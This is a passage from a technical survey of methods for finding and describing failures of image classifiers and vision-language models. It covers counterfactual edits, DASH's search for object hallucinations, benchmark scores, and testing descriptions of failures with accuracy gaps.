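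In one task, a copyright tag pasted onto photographs tended to accompany smiles, and a ResNet-18 learned to rely on the tag. DiME changed the answer on 88.5% of photographs, but only 12.4% of those edits also worked on the copy. The paper's own method, SCE, changed 94% of answers, and all of its edits worked on the copy.

SCE follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the target model, but stops only when the target itself changes its answer. Because SCE sometimes succeeds less often than its rivals, it is fairer to compare the methods by the product of the two rates, which is the share of all photographs for which a method found an edit that worked on both the model and its copy. These products are shown below. ACE, the third method shown, filters an adversarial pattern through a diffusion model.

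| Task | DiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 91% | 97% | 75% |
| Blond hair | 59% | 41% | 89% |
| Smile with copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 11% | 19% | 94% |
| Smile with copyright tag, vision transformer | 14% | 32% | 42% |
| Brightness of a square | 9% | 3% | 96% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | 41% | 16% | 53% |

SCE does best on every task except the plain smile. Part of its lead may come from the test itself, since edits found by following one trained copy of the target are more likely to work on another. The objection about auxiliary models also applies to SCE, although its auxiliary model at least imitates the target.

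### From one edit to a hypothesis

In the blond hair task, a tester could use edits to form a hypothesis about why a classifier fails. The classifier labels people in photographs as "blond" or "not blond", and few of the men in its training photographs are blond. Suppose it labels a blond man "not blond" and nobody knows why. The tester takes a correctly classified photograph of a blond woman and searches for an edit that changes the answer to "not blond".

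The first edit darkens her hair. This shows that hair colour affects the answer, as it should. But one edit shows only one way to change the answer, so the tester can't conclude from it that the classifier is sound.

SCE therefore searches again while blocking the changes it has already made. With hair colour blocked, the next edit keeps the hair blond but makes the face more masculine, for example by adding a beard. The answer still becomes "not blond". This suggests that the classifier tends to treat men as not blond, which would explain the original failure. The tester can check this hypothesis with photographs of blond men. In SCE's experiments, one photograph usually yielded only one or two distinct edits, so a tester should repeat the search on many photographs.

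The second edit probably changes several things at once. Beards, missing makeup and broad jaws tend to occur together in photographs, so a generator tends to produce them together. Oueslati and colleagues saw this when they used C-VCE to change images of women into images of men. The makeup disappeared, but the hair kept its length because the training photographs included long-haired men.

A tester can separate such changes by undoing them one at a time. Suppose the classifier answers "blond" whenever its score is above zero, and the woman's photograph scores 2.0. Adding the beard lowers the score by 1.3, removing the makeup lowers it by 0.9, and changing the jaw has no effect. The edited image scores −0.2, so the classifier no longer answers "blond".

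| Change undone | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | not blond |
| Jaw | −0.2 | not blond |
| Makeup | 0.7 | blond |
| Beard | 1.1 | blond |

The jaw is irrelevant, and neither the beard nor the makeup is enough alone. A tester who blamed only the beard would expect an error on a face with both a beard and makeup, which this classifier would get right. With real models, the effects of separate changes on the score seldom add up this simply, so the tester may also have to try combinations of changes.

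### Repairing a classifier with edited photographs

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use edits to remove shortcuts like these. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Their procedure, CFKD, has four steps:

1. Use SCE to edit each training photograph until the classifier changes its answer.
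2. Ask a teacher whether the feature that defines the label has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the edited image to the training set with its original label. An image of a woman turned into a blond man keeps the label "blond".
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

The teacher only has to recognise blond hair, not name the shortcut. This makes the procedure attractive for faults that are hard to describe, although every shortcut in the study had a name.

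The researchers measured accuracy separately for each of the two labels, with and without the shortcut, and averaged the four results so that common combinations would not count more than rare ones. They used 1,000 images with a strong link between label and shortcut in every task except the follicle task.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
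| Smile | copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The follicle task is the most realistic. Biologists tell the two stages apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but later-stage follicles are usually larger, and the classifier had learned to rely on size. SCE's edits changed the follicle's size before the repair and the cells around the egg afterwards.

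CFKD and the methods compared with it all had help that a developer would often lack. The other methods received perfect labels for the shortcut. CFKD's teacher in these tests was a network trained on data in which the researchers had removed the link between label and shortcut. Anyone with such a network could use it in place of the faulty classifier. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but only in a test on the squares, where the answers are obvious. In the same test, a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the gain came from the teacher's judgments, not the extra images.

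The quality of the edits also mattered. On the tissue samples, replacing SCE with DiME lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 48.4%, so the attempted repair made the model worse. Replacing SCE with ACE made no difference. On smiles, ACE did as well as SCE.

### The cost of named concepts

C-VCE's edits are easy to report because the person requesting an edit chooses a named attribute. But each attribute also needs labelled training photographs, so C-VCE can't offer an edit for something nobody has named or labelled, such as a particular mottled background. Methods that follow the target model's gradient don't need a list of attributes and could change the mottling directly, but a viewer would have to compare the pictures before and after the edit to work out what changed.

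C-VCE also works poorly on unusual combinations of attributes that do have names. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, C-VCE changed the classifier's answer on only 1.3% of faces, compared with 74.8% for the DVCE version. They regard this as a strength, because the DVCE version added unconvincing beards while C-VCE kept to changes that were likely given its training photographs. But it is a serious limitation for someone looking for failures, because a classifier is most likely to fail on combinations it has seldom seen. Blond men, for example, are also rare in those photographs.

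## From optimised image to recurring failure: a comparison with word-led search

One optimised image that fools a model is weak evidence of a systematic failure. Suppose a search produces an image of beads, and a vision-language model identifies a leopard in it. The beads may have caused the error, but so may a quirk of the generator that no camera would reproduce, or a faint pattern that the optimiser added. If the model also identifies leopards in ordinary photographs of beads taken by different people, then the beads are the likely cause and the failure is systematic.

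### How DASH checks a failure

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, automated this check. Their system looks for object hallucinations, in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't in the picture. It builds on DiG-IN, the generator search by the same three researchers, and adds a search for real photographs. For the object "leopard", it works as follows:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1, writes 50 prompts for scenes that often accompany leopards but don't contain one. It then checks the list against its instructions and rewrites it.
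2. A fast version of the generator Stable Diffusion XL draws a picture from each prompt in a single denoising step. An optimiser adjusts the latent and the conditioning vectors for 25 rounds, and DASH keeps the picture with the lowest loss.
3. CLIP finds the most similar photographs in ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images.
4. DASH keeps a photograph if the target model answers "yes" when asked about a leopard, while an object detector, OWLv2, gives a leopard a probability of no more than 0.1.
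5. DASH fetches the neighbours of each photograph it kept and applies the same two tests to them.
6. It removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining photographs into clusters.

The optimiser in step 2 minimises the sum of two losses:

L_model = −log p("yes" | image, question about the object),

L_detector = −log(1 − p_det(object | image)).

L_model is small when the target gives the object a high probability, and L_detector is small when the detector gives it a low one. A picture of a real leopard might get 0.99 from the target and 0.90 from the detector, for a total loss of 0.01 + 2.30 = 2.31. A picture without a leopard that gets 0.79 from the target and close to 0 from the detector has a total loss of 0.24.

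That 79% comes from a real run on PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model. The starting prompt was "A close-up of a rock's cracks and fissures", and PaliGemma gave "yes" a probability of 4% on the first picture. This was only 6% after ten rounds, but jumped to 75% by round 15 and reached 79% by round 25. Beads had appeared in the picture, though the prompt didn't mention them. The detector's probability of a leopard stayed at zero throughout. CLIP was then used to find real photographs of beads in which PaliGemma also reported a leopard.

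In another run, an image of a shelf of scented lotions changed into one of a person shopping for bath bombs, and PaliGemma falsely detected a bathtub. Its probability of answering "yes" reached 71% at round 20 but fell to 47% by round 25. Because of such drops, DASH keeps the best image rather than the last. The matching cluster contains 31 photographs of bath bombs.

Up to 30% of the LAION web images may be copies, so without removing duplicates, one widely shared picture could look like a recurring failure. DASH measures visual similarity with a separate model, DreamSim, and drops any photograph whose similarity to another is above 0.9. It then merges groups of photographs as long as the average DreamSim distance between them is at most 0.6.

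SNAFUE also replaces synthetic images with natural ones, but it pastes them into other photographs. DASH searches for whole, existing photographs, so the images it finds are closer to what a user might upload.

### What each arm found

Augustin and colleagues ran DASH in two ways. The optimised arm followed all six steps, while the word arm skipped step 2 and searched for photographs with the text prompts themselves. With 380 object names and 50 prompts per name, each arm made 19,000 queries per target model. The table gives the number of clusters each arm found.

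| Target model | Word arm | Optimised arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 1,892 | 3,895 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 3,632 | 4,632 | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 2,001 | 3,229 | 1.6 |

The clusters contain about 950,000 photographs, or roughly 50 each. Chance can't explain this many clusters. On POPE, a standard test with questions about absent objects, PaliGemma wrongly answers "yes" about 3% of the time. If each query fetched 20 unrelated photographs, at least five would get a wrong "yes" in about one query in 3,900. At that rate, 19,000 queries would produce about five such groups, compared with the thousands of clusters found.

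The word arm's clusters usually make sense. For "fireboat" it found images of police spraying crowds with water cannons, and for "puck" it found frozen ponds. The optimised arm found stacked oranges for "puck", door wreaths for "strawberry" and blue furniture for "bluehead", which is a fish. These failures had not been proposed beforehand, but they are easy to name from the photographs. A few others are harder to summarise, such as the unusual images it found for "hat" and "balloon", which have no logical connection to the object.

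The optimised queries had their clearest advantage on common objects, where they found significantly more photographs per object than the word-led queries did. Failures on these objects were scarcer. DASH found failures most easily for objects that are rare in the OpenImages collection, where the rarest group averages only 506 training images per object. This pattern fits the earlier estimate that a directed search is worthwhile mainly when ordinary sampling seldom finds an error.

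### Errors made by the detector

To check the detector, the researchers labelled ten random photographs per object from the optimised arm's results on PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous, such as aerial views in which a barn could be a house. The other 87% were clear errors. In the same kind of check on POPE, 35 of the 137 photographs that had apparently caused false alarms in PaliGemma did contain the object and 31 were ambiguous, so only about half were clear errors.

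Most of the detector's mistakes involved a few objects. It did not count trucks or vans as cars, and it missed plush mice and coloured eggs. Retrieval makes this kind of mistake worse, because if the detector misses one plush mouse, it will probably miss the similar ones that CLIP fetches next, and DASH will report a whole cluster of "hallucinated" mice that are really in the photographs. People should check a few photographs from each cluster before anyone acts on it, because some clusters can be entirely wrong even when the overall rate is 87%.

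The judge problem also applies to the detector, because the optimised arm uses it both in the loss and as the final judge. Optimisation could therefore steer the search towards objects that the detector misses. The human check covered only the optimised arm, so it can't show whether the word arm's clusters are cleaner. Still, false clusters are unlikely to explain the optimised arm's whole lead on PaliGemma, because 51% of its clusters would have to be false to cancel that lead, even if every cluster from the word arm were real. For LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, 22% would be enough, and nobody labelled that model's photographs in the same way.

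### Limits of the comparison

The optimised arm starts from the same 50 prompts, so it isn't an alternative to searching with words. Its results show that optimisation can add to a list of prompts, but not what it would find without one.

The word arm was also limited by its instructions, which told Llama to list things that frequently appear with the object and not to combine elements that are unlikely to occur together. The second rule excludes a fly on a printed barcode. Llama also wrote its prompts without seeing any failures. Earlier word-led systems found more when each round built on the last, so a fairer comparison would ask Llama for odd combinations and show it what had worked. DASH does give the word arm some feedback, because it searches around each failing photograph in both arms, but this search covers only similar pictures.

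The two arms also differ in whether they search with a sentence or a picture, and CLIP may return more varied or more useful photographs for a picture even without optimisation. A third arm that searches with an unoptimised picture generated from each prompt could separate the effect of optimisation from that of using pictures. If that arm found 3,000 clusters on PaliGemma, more than half of the apparent benefit of optimisation would come from using pictures.

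Optimisation costs far more per query. One picture takes about 50 seconds for PaliGemma on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so 19,000 pictures take

19,000 × 50 / 3,600 ≈ 264 hours,

or 11 days on one card. Equal numbers of queries therefore give the optimised arm a much larger budget. With the same 11 days, the word arm could have tried many more prompts, though later ones would probably repeat earlier ideas.

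The number of clusters is only a rough measure of the number of failures. For "ptarmigan", a mountain bird, the word arm found 7 clusters with 613 photographs on PaliGemma. The optimised arm found 21 clusters with 5,079 photographs, three quarters of them in just four clusters. Many clusters from both arms show mountain scenery, so several may reflect a single fault. That fault might come from the many peaks and ridges named after the bird, although the researchers checked several photographs and found mountains with unrelated names. The optimised arm also found auroras and surreal artwork, which look like new failures.

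For "Baumkuchen", a German layered cake, the optimised arm found 40 clusters on LLaVA-NeXT Mistral and the word arm found 17, although the optimised arm had only 13% more photographs. Some of its clusters, such as Christmas decorations and traditional crafts, repeated clusters the word arm had already found. Others were new, including 111 photographs of fountain pens and 66 of wooden kitchen utensils. The totals in the table don't show how many clusters only one arm found, which would be the most useful figure.

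### Failures that retrieval loses

Both arms find photographs through CLIP, which learned from captions, so its nearest neighbours tend to share things that captions mention. This favours failures with names. Suppose one optimised picture causes an error because it shows beads, and another because its lichen background has a certain mottling. CLIP fetches 50 neighbours of each. Perhaps 40 of the first set show beads, while all of the second set show lichen but only one has the right mottling. If each property causes an error half the time, the expected numbers of failing photographs are

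beads: 40 × 0.5 = 20,

mottling: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The smallest clusters in DASH's full listings for "ptarmigan" and "Baumkuchen" have five photographs. If five is the minimum, the beads would easily pass the check, but the mottling would usually be removed. The optimiser may have found other unnameable failures that the check removed, so the many nameable clusters don't show that most failures have names. A failure can also be missed because the collection has too few examples of it, even if it is easy to name, like "a fly on a barcode".

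A tester can recover some of these cases by searching with the target model's own embeddings, as SNAFUE does. Embedding billions of photographs this way is impractical for most teams, but a million would take about 14 hours at 20 photographs a second. If an optimised picture still has no failing neighbours, the tester should keep it in a separate file, because the failure may not be an artefact.

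### A second comparison on a smaller collection

In *GHOST*, Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), an outside team, got the opposite result when they ran both arms of DASH on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model. The search service for ReLAION-5B is private, so they searched 118,000 photographs from COCO, a much smaller collection of everyday scenes. For ten common objects, the word arm found 57 photographs that fooled the model, compared with 42 for the optimised arm.

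| Object | Word arm | Optimised arm |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 42 | 20 |
| Clock | 11 | 13 |
| Knife | 2 | 0 |
| Suitcase | 1 | 3 |
| Bus | 1 | 0 |
| Vase | 0 | 3 |
| Boat | 0 | 2 |
| Carrot | 0 | 1 |

Neither arm found anything for traffic lights or toilets. The reversal comes entirely from bottles; without them, the optimised arm leads by 22 photographs to 15. Neither margin means much, because the counts are small, photographs of the same object tend to fail together, and nobody grouped them into clusters.

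COCO was also a poor collection to search. Augustin and colleagues took photographs that fooled PaliGemma, such as colourful Wellington boots that it reported as an apple, and looked up the most similar photographs in COCO and in Objects365, which has 1.7 million images. None of the matches they show caused the error. An optimised query can find an unusual kind of picture only if the collection contains it. With a collection as small as COCO, a tester may do better to run the target model on all 118,000 photographs.

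The outside team also could not run the optimised arm on a LLaVA model, even with an 80-gigabyte graphics card. The original researchers report running it on their LLaVA-NeXT models with a 40-gigabyte card, at about a minute per picture. Memory use therefore depends heavily on the implementation, which makes the optimised arm harder to reproduce than the word arm.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues developed a cheaper search of their own, GHOST. It starts from a photograph without the object and changes only the photograph's CLIP embedding, c. It minimises

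−log p("yes" | Π(c), question) + λ₁ · cos(c, t) + λ₂ · ‖c − c₀‖²,

where c₀ is the original embedding and t is the embedding of text describing the object. A small network, Π, converts c into the form that the target model normally receives from its own image encoder. The second term keeps the object itself out of the picture, and the third keeps the picture close to the original. Only after the optimisation does a generator draw an image from c. No gradient has to pass through the generator, so GHOST needs about 10 seconds per image, roughly a fifth of DASH's time.

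GHOST succeeded on 29.9% of 9,423 photographs for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with about 0.1% for DASH on COCO. These rates measure different things, because GHOST counts the photographs it can turn into a picture that fools the model, whereas DASH counts existing photographs that already do. In one of GHOST's pictures, a banana's stem has come to resemble the edge of a knife, and the model reports a knife. People reported seeing the target object in 13.7% of the images made for Qwen2.5-VL, so some of the successes aren't errors. GHOST also doesn't look for photographs of real bananas that cause the same error. A tester could do this by running DASH from step 3 with GHOST's images as queries.

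### Scores on DASH-B

Augustin and colleagues turned part of their results into a benchmark, DASH-B. It covers 70 objects, with 1,341 photographs that lack the object in question and 1,341 that contain it. A photograph without the object qualified only if it fooled two further models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. The benchmark therefore concentrates on failures that several models share. It combines the results of both arms, so a score can't show which arm's failures are harder to fix.

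A model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The table shows part of the benchmark's leaderboard.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct when object is absent | Correct when object is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 77.0% | 95.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 77.5% | 57.3% | 97.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 74.1% | 50.3% | 97.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 62.0% | 26.4% | 97.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna | 53.7% | 10.4% | 96.9% |

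*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) reports scores for some newer open models and tests a form of training that relies on words. A language model changes one detail in phrases from image captions, so "car with yellow bumper" might become "car with chrome bumper". The model being trained then learns to prefer answers that reject the false version.

| Model | POPE | DASH-B | DASH-B after training |
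|---|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM-12B | 88.0% | 79.0% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 88.6% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.2% | 58.0% | 57.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 89.5% | 55.8% | 61.3% |

InternVL-3.5-14B has the best score of the five on POPE and the worst on DASH-B. If it recognises about 97% of objects that are present, as the earlier InternVL models did, its accuracy of 55.8% implies that it is right about absent objects only

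2 × 55.8 − 97 ≈ 15%

of the time. Searching a large web collection therefore exposes a weakness that POPE's everyday photographs miss. Larger models aren't reliably better, either. *DO-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern: scaling often helps models to recognise what is in a scene, yet their expectations can still override what the picture shows.

Training on altered captions raised three of the four DASH-B scores without using any photographs from DASH. This suggests that some of the failures that image search found come from a general tendency to agree with the question, which developers can reduce without knowing about specific cases such as beads or bath bombs. The models in both tables date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores provide little evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

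Developers can also train models on the failures. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on photographs that DASH had found for it, which reduced its hallucinations. They included photographs that do contain the objects it had hallucinated, so that the model would not learn to answer "no" to everything. In a small test by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on GHOST's images raised its POPE score from 88.7 to 93.2 but lowered its captioning score from 72.8 to 71.5.

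### Closed models

Only step 2 of DASH needs the target model's gradients. The word-led search needs only the model's answers, so a tester can run it on a closed model through an API. Retrieval, the search around failing photographs, and clustering also work without access to the weights.

To use optimisation in testing a closed model, a tester can search on an open model and try the results on the closed one. In Augustin and colleagues' tests, photographs found through optimisation mostly fooled other models somewhat less often than photographs found through word-led search. This makes sense, because the optimiser follows one model's peculiarities. But many failures carry over. GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the object in 23% of the DASH-B photographs that did not contain it, although DASH had searched only on PaliGemma and two LLaVA-NeXT models.

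Generated images can transfer even more often. The table gives the share of GHOST's successful images that also fooled two closed models.

| Model used for the search | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.5% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.1V | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Some of these answers may be correct, since people also saw the object in some of the images. The table also includes any errors caused by redrawing alone. A tester could measure those errors by redrawing the original photographs without a search.

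A tester can also optimise directly against the closed model's answers with a method like Wang and Cullina's, which needs about 1,000 queries per image, or about 600,000 for 600 images. Transfer from an open model needs one query per image, so it makes sense to try it first and keep direct optimisation for the few objects that matter most.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Published figures for PaliGemma suggest which search to run first. The word arm found about 0.10 clusters per query and the optimised arm about 0.205. Suppose that fetching and testing the photographs for one query takes 10 seconds. An optimised query then takes 60 seconds, and the yields per hour are

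words: 360 queries × 0.10 ≈ 36 clusters,

optimisation: 60 queries × 0.205 ≈ 12 clusters.

Word-led search is about three times as productive at first. It remains more productive until its yield falls to 0.205 × 10/60 ≈ 0.034 new clusters per query, or about one every 29 queries. The switch to optimisation should come later if many of the clusters found by optimisation repeat those already found with words.

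The exact point depends on the target, so a tester should measure both yields. With 100 hours on one graphics card and 72 objects to test, the work could go as follows:

1. Spend 10 hours on words. This allows 3,600 queries, or 50 per object. Ask the language model for unlikely combinations as well as familiar ones, and store every answer the target gives.
2. Spend 10 hours on optimisation, which allows 600 queries, or about eight per object. Start from prompts that produced no failures, so that the optimiser doesn't rediscover known ones.
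3. Cluster the photographs from both searches together, and credit a search only with clusters that the other one missed.
4. Have people look at ten photographs from each of a random sample of new clusters from each search. Scale down a search's count by the share of its sampled clusters that turn out to be false.
5. Divide the next 60 hours into six blocks of 10. Give each block to the search that most recently found more new, real clusters per hour, but reserve one of the six for the other search in case its yield has changed.
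6. Spend the last 20 hours on optimised pictures with no failing neighbours. Look for neighbours again using the target's own embeddings, and redraw each picture from 20 new latents while keeping its conditioning vectors. Save the settings and the pictures if the error keeps coming back.

The two searches should also exchange results between blocks. Once the optimiser has found that beads cause an error, a language model can suggest buttons, sequins and mosaic tiles, each of which takes 10 seconds to test instead of 60. In turn, a prompt that raises the target's probability of "yes" from 4% to 30% gives the optimiser a better starting point than one that leaves it at 4%, even though neither has produced a failure.

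The 20 hours in the last step will probably yield fewer clusters than another two blocks of word queries. They are still worth setting aside, because a tester who always uses the method that yields the most clusters will keep finding failures that CLIP can match to existing photographs, and those failures tend to have names already.

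## Testing a description of a failure against new images

A cluster of failing photographs is of little use to an engineer until someone describes the failure in words, such as "the classifier fails on flies that sit on flowers". The team can then collect more photographs of flies on flowers, or avoid using the model in gardens. A wrong description wastes that effort. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) add in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that acting on a wrong description may even make the model worse on other groups.

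### The accuracy gap

To test a sentence, the tester gathers new images of the class that fit it, runs the model on them and computes

gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on the images that fit.

Johnson and colleagues count a sentence as correct if the gap is more than 20 percentage points, but a team working on medical scans might act on a gap of five points.

Suppose the model recognises 85% of all flies but only 60% of flies on flowers. The gap is 25 points, so the sentence passes. If those figures come from 100 photographs of flies and 40 of flies on flowers, the standard error of the gap is

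√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 40) ≈ 0.085,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 42 points. The model almost certainly does worse on flowers, but the true gap could still be below 20. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 565 photographs of each kind.

A sentence can also fit every failing image in a slice and have no gap. Suppose the class has 1,000 photographs and the model gets 150 of them wrong, so its accuracy is 85%. In 200 of the photographs the camera is behind the fly, and the model gets 30 of those wrong, so its accuracy on them is also 85% and the gap is zero. An algorithm that looks for similar errors might still return 20 of those 30 as a slice. "A fly seen from behind" describes all 20, but the slice leaves out the 170 flies seen from behind that the model recognised.

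*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. A model may be right about 90% of zebras with people, but an algorithm that returns only the 10% it gets wrong makes its accuracy on such images look like zero.

### How Domino and PlaneSpot group errors

Johnson and colleagues tested two algorithms that sort labelled photographs into slices. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, embed each photograph with CLIP and then fit a mixture model, which treats the photographs as coming from several overlapping clusters. The weight of cluster j for a photograph is proportional to

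P(j) · P(embedding | j) · P(true label | j)^γ · P(model's answer | j)^γ.

Photographs in a cluster tend to share the same kind of error when γ is large and mainly look alike when it is small. Domino returns the clusters in which the model's answers differ most from the true labels.

PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, uses the target model's own embeddings. It compresses each embedding to two numbers, adds the model's confidence in the right label as a third, and fits a mixture model to cluster the images. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster with 30 errors in 50 photographs scores 0.6 × 30 = 18, so it ranks above a cluster with 9 errors in 10, which scores 8.1.

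Plumb and colleagues compared the algorithms on models they had trained to fail on chosen groups of COCO photographs, such as elephants with people. On average, PlaneSpot found 48% of the groups chosen for a model and Domino found 38%. In tests on simple synthetic images, many of the algorithms' misses happened because they merged several groups the model failed on into one cluster, which no single sentence can describe well.

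### What fifteen people wrote

Participants in the planted-fault study chose a trigger from eight options, but Johnson and colleagues had 15 computer science students write their own descriptions. The model was a ResNet-18 with no planted faults that detected objects in COCO photographs. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of random errors. Each student saw the top 20 images from each of 12 slices. For each slice, they described one group of images on which the model seemed to do badly, marked the images that matched their description and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

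This gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers found enough matching images to test 136 of them, and 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The significance tests treated every hypothesis as independent, although each student wrote twelve, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

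PlaneSpot had found more of the planted groups, but people did better with Domino, possibly because its CLIP embeddings favour things that captions mention.

The students found slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images in a slice, compared with 9 of 20 random errors. But descriptions that fitted more images were not more likely to be correct (the correlation was 0.06, which is not significant). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions written from the two algorithms' slices.

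Three students described each slice. All three gave the same description for only 10 of the 40 slices from the two algorithms, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 12 slices, all three descriptions differed. The researchers counted two descriptions as the same if either of two annotators did, so agreement would be lower under a stricter rule. They suggest that a team could treat the differing descriptions as hypotheses to discuss. A good fit doesn't show which description is right, so the team would have to test them all.

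### How the choice of new images changes the result

Testers seldom have a list of every image that fits a description. Johnson and colleagues ranked the photographs of an object by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted. They needed at least 15 fitting photographs to run the test.

CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in 58% of all the broccoli photographs. The researchers therefore measured the model's accuracy on the class using the closest 100. If the model detected broccoli in 50% of the photographs that fitted a given description, its accuracy on them would be 38 points below its accuracy on the closest 100, but 8 points below its accuracy on the whole class.

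They repeated the analysis in two other ways. One compared the same samples with the whole class. The other also used the whole class, but ranked photographs by how much better they fitted the sentence than they fitted the object's name alone. The table gives the share of hypotheses that passed.

| Images shown to students | Against the closest 100 | Against the whole class | New ranking, whole class |
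|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

In a small check on five sentences, 75% of the photographs from the new ranking fitted the sentence, compared with 48% from the original. But the model's accuracy on the fitting photographs was 30% with the new ranking and 47% with the original, so the new ranking seems to favour harder images. Domino came first and random errors last under every method. The study is therefore good evidence about which slices help people more, but weak evidence about how often their descriptions are right.

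The researchers also drew their samples from the same photographs that the algorithms had sorted. A sample could therefore include some of the errors that had prompted the sentence, which would widen the gap. A tester should exclude those errors. When a property is common, random sampling avoids the ranking problem too. If a fifth of the photographs of flies show them on flowers, a person who labels 200 at random, without seeing the model's answers, will find about 40. If the share is 1%, finding 40 takes about 4,000 labels.

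### Descriptions written by models

Domino can also describe its slices. It subtracts the average embedding of the class from the average embedding of the slice, then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose CLIP embedding is closest to the difference. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on groups whose names they knew. The right name or a synonym ranked first for 35% to 41% of the groups and in the top ten for 49% to 57%, depending on why the model did badly on them.

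*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, a system that looks for what is more common in one set of images than in another. VisDiff captions 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. CLIP then scores every image against each proposal, and VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well they separate the two sets. The researchers tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of sets with known differences. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, its first answer scored 61% and the best of its first five scored 80%.

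GPT-4 also judged the answers, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with the average scores of four people. But GPT-4 had written the sentences behind most of the pairs, including all the hardest ones, so those pairs can test only differences that GPT-4 can put into words.

A tester can describe failures by comparing images the model got wrong with images it got right. The comparison should include all the errors, not just one slice of them. For example, "seen from behind" fits 30 of the 150 errors on flies and 170 of the 850 correct answers. That is 20% of each, so the description doesn't help distinguish errors from correct answers. If the tester instead compares the correct answers with a slice of errors that all show flies from behind, the description fits 100% of the slice and only 20% of the correct answers, which makes it look excellent.

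*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) starts from counterfactual edits and uses language and vision-language models to turn them into general explanations of what the classifier relies on. It tests an explanation by changing images accordingly and measuring the effect on the classifier's answers. The researchers tried this on rendered shapes, faces and driving scenes, and report that it revealed unexpected biases.

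Editing images can separate causes that are mixed together in the accuracy gap. For example, flies on flowers may also tend to be smaller in the picture than other flies. If adding flowers to photographs lowers accuracy by only three points when the gap is 25, most of the gap probably has another cause. The description would still predict where the model fails, but training on more images with flowers might not help.

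*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (December 2025) explains one classifier decision at a time. It finds the six internal features that contributed most to the classifier's output and uses MACO to make an image that activates them. It translates the classifier's embedding of that image into CLIP's space and returns the three closest phrases from a list of about 130 for each label. When a classifier labelled a water snake "stick insect", the phrases included "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". The researchers infer that the classifier mistook background twigs for an insect's limbs.

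The researchers' main check compared the phrases with images that the method itself had made, which favours the method. Against the original ImageNet photographs, an older method did better on every measure. In another test, the researchers gradually revealed the parts of a photograph that matched the phrases and tracked the classifier's score for the photograph's label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was only 0.008 to 0.042 higher than with random phrases. They acknowledge that a plausible phrase may not describe what the classifier actually used, and that the method can't return a phrase missing from its list. An accuracy-gap test of the snake explanation would compare the classifier's accuracy on water snakes among twigs with its accuracy on water snakes in general.

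Other systems also produce fluent text. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) optimises prompts until a diffusion model draws images that strongly activate a classifier, and uses language models to explain the classifier's behaviour. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) presents a system for describing sets of images and reports that it did well in a user study of readability and overall quality. Readability is useful in a failure report, but it is not evidence of an accuracy gap.

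### Evaluations from 2026

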